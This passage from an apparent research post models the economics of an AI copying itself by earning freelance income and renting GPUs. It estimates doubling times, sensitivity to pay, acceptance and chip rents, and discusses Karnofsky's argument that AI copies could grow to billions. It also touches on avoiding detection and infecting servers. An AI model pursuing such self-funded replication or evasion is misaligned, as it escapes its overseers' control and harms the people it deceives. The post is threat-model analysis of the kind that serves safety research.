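The example leaves out the other limits. If each copy needed no more than one H100-equivalent, finding enough chips would be difficult but possible. Finding clients and avoiding detection would be harder. In month 6 the copies would have to complete nearly 5,000 average-priced freelance projects, and by month 9 they would be taking in money at an annual rate of about $640 million. North Korea's remote workers bring in a similar amount, and eleven governments are tracking them.

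A larger market would raise the maximum number of copies, and reaching it would take only a little longer. Fully remote US jobs could support about 24 million copies at $50,000 a year, 480 times as many as the market in the example. If copies could get hired for those jobs as easily, their number would level off at 48 million instead of 100,000, and getting there would take less than six months longer. At five copies per chip, 48 million copies would need nearly 10 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of all those now running, so a shortage of chips would probably stop the growth before falling pay did.

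### Which inputs matter most

The table shows how the doubling time with rented computing changes when one input doubles or halves. A dash means the generous case has no fees to change.

| Change | Generous case | Cautious case |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 5.3 days | 77 days |
| Pay doubles, or running cost halves | 4.5 days | 22 days |
| Pay, acceptance or billable time halves, or running cost doubles | 6.5 days | loses money |
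| Delay halves | 2.7 days | 39 days |
| Delay doubles | 10.6 days | 154 days |
| Fees and losses halve | – | 45 days |
| Fees and losses double | – | loses money |

In the cautious case, pay, acceptance, billable time and running cost affect growth most. They tie because R is proportional to each of the first three and inversely proportional to running cost. When the factors improve, the delay has the next largest effect, followed by fees. In the generous case, the delay matters most and nothing else makes much difference. Doubling R speeds up growth more than halving the delay does when R is below 2, and less when R is above 2.

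How much money the AI starts with does not affect the doubling time. Starting with $20,000 instead of $10,000 saves one doubling, which takes 5 days in the generous case and 77 days in the cautious one.

Estimates of the doubling time are most sensitive to small errors when R is close to 1, because ln R is then nearly equal to R − 1, the small difference between what a copy collects and what it costs, relative to that cost. In the cautious case, which assumes a 50% acceptance rate, the doubling time would fall to 46 days if the rate were 60% and rise to 14 months if it were 40%. No test of AI freelancers measures acceptance precisely enough to distinguish between these rates.

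Changes in rent can have an equally large effect. 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, reports that the rent for an H100 rose from $2.69 to $3.28 an hour in the month to early September. If a copy needs a whole H100 and collects $3.50 an hour, its money would double in 79 days at the lower rent and 320 days at the higher one. By mid-October the transaction index that EconoTimes reported was $2.74, at which the doubling time would again be about 85 days. An AI in this position could not plan its growth even a few months ahead.

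### Why the inputs move together

Changing one input at a time shows which ones matter, but it can mislead as a forecast, because an AI good enough to raise acceptance also pushes up chip rents. In the cautious case, raising acceptance from 50% to 75% shortens the doubling time from 77 days to 31. If the running cost also rose by 40%, the doubling time would be 61 days, and if it rose by 50%, the doubling time would be back to 77 days.

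Something like this happened in early 2026. SemiAnalysis attributes much of the rise in one-year H100 contract prices to growing demand for coding agents, video generation and open models. It argues that if AI tools return five to ten times what they cost, rents can rise a lot before customers cut back. The investor Tunguz reports that the rent for a B200 rose from $2.31 to $4.95 in six weeks that spring, and that such jumps tended to coincide with major model releases. The timing alone is weak evidence, because developers release models so often that many jumps would fall near a release by chance.

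So far, higher GPU rents have offset only part of the benefit of better models. Over the past year, the best score on the Remote Labor Index has risen much faster than the price of one-year H100 contracts, even allowing for the agents' better tools and larger budgets. But the best models also cost more per token, and an operator who buys tokens pays that increase regardless of GPU rents.

Other inputs are linked too. For example, a frozen account makes f, u and T worse at once. If rivals have an equally good model, pay falls as acceptance rises. To sustain a high R, an AI must be better or cheaper than other AIs, and it may not be even if it is as good as any human professional.

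A simulation that draws each input independently would therefore produce too many extreme results. For example, some runs would combine excellent work, pay at human rates and cheap chips, but that combination could last only while few other AIs did the same work.

### Billions of copies, dry tinder and slow growth

In the appendix to *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Karnofsky reports Shulman's argument about what could happen if people had human-level AI but deliberately let it use only a tiny part of the world's computing power. Anyone who could rent a lot of computing power could then create many AIs, which could earn money and do research that led to still more AIs. Shulman describes this situation as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". In Karnofsky's example, a single AI breaks into enough servers to make its first few copies, and its later growth might look to outsiders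 like a group of people renting computers for quantitative trading.

This argument depends on a high R, which is plausible in such a world because few other copies would be pushing down pay or bidding up rents. It also depends on there being many chips for the AI to rent and a short delay before it gets paid. Clients would still be hard to find, which may be why Karnofsky's example has the AI trading instead of freelancing. A trader doesn't need clients, but it needs capital and a strategy that works.

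In late 2026, AI companies already use a large share of the chips, so a newcomer would have to outbid them or take what they leave. The recent fall in rents makes that somewhat easier, but a surplus of chips that lowers B300 rents by 10% is small compared with what would be available if most computing power were free for AI to take over.

Karnofsky claims that the AI population could soon reach "billions or more", starting from several hundred million copies held by a developer. Growing tenfold would take 3.3 doublings, or about 18 days at the generous case's rate. A developer can use money to redirect existing chips quickly, but few would be left to redirect with hundreds of millions of copies already running. Growth would then depend on the world's chip capacity, which doubles only about every nine months. At that pace, growing tenfold would take two and a half years.

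More efficient software could make up much of the difference. If the computing needed for each copy also fell fivefold a year, in line with the slower end of Epoch AI's recent estimate, the population could grow tenfold in about 11 months. Karnofsky's billions of copies therefore depend more on efficiency research than on income from remote work. For the copies to cover their own costs, clients would also have to keep finding uses for them, so remote work would have to substitute easily for work done in person.

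The revised February model, which compared the costs of AI and human labour, suggests that copies could make money but that their growth would be slow and visible. It treats setting up a freelance business as a single job of about 160 hours. With a half-life of 16 hours and k = 0.7, an AI would have about a 3% chance of succeeding, or a 27% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. If it succeeded, it and a second AI checking its work might earn $2 million to $3 million a year from about nine clients. The model's author doubts that the two AIs could reliably plan a larger expansion, though they could use their income to buy access to better models as they came out.

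This view holds only if the AI is still much worse than people at long projects, or if R is only a little above 1 and there is a steady risk of detection. The first condition may well be true of present models, but it conflicts with the assumption of human-level ability, since people set up and expand businesses. The other two conditions could hold for a human-level AI, especially if many lawful copies were already competing for the same work and chips.

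North Korea's experience gives the sceptical view limited support. Its remote workers earn far more than they cost, yet their total revenue fell slightly in 2024. The country may have run short of trained programmers, which would not limit an AI. If it instead ran short of willing helpers, usable identities or employers who don't check, an AI hiding in the same way would face the same shortage, and making more copies of itself would not help.
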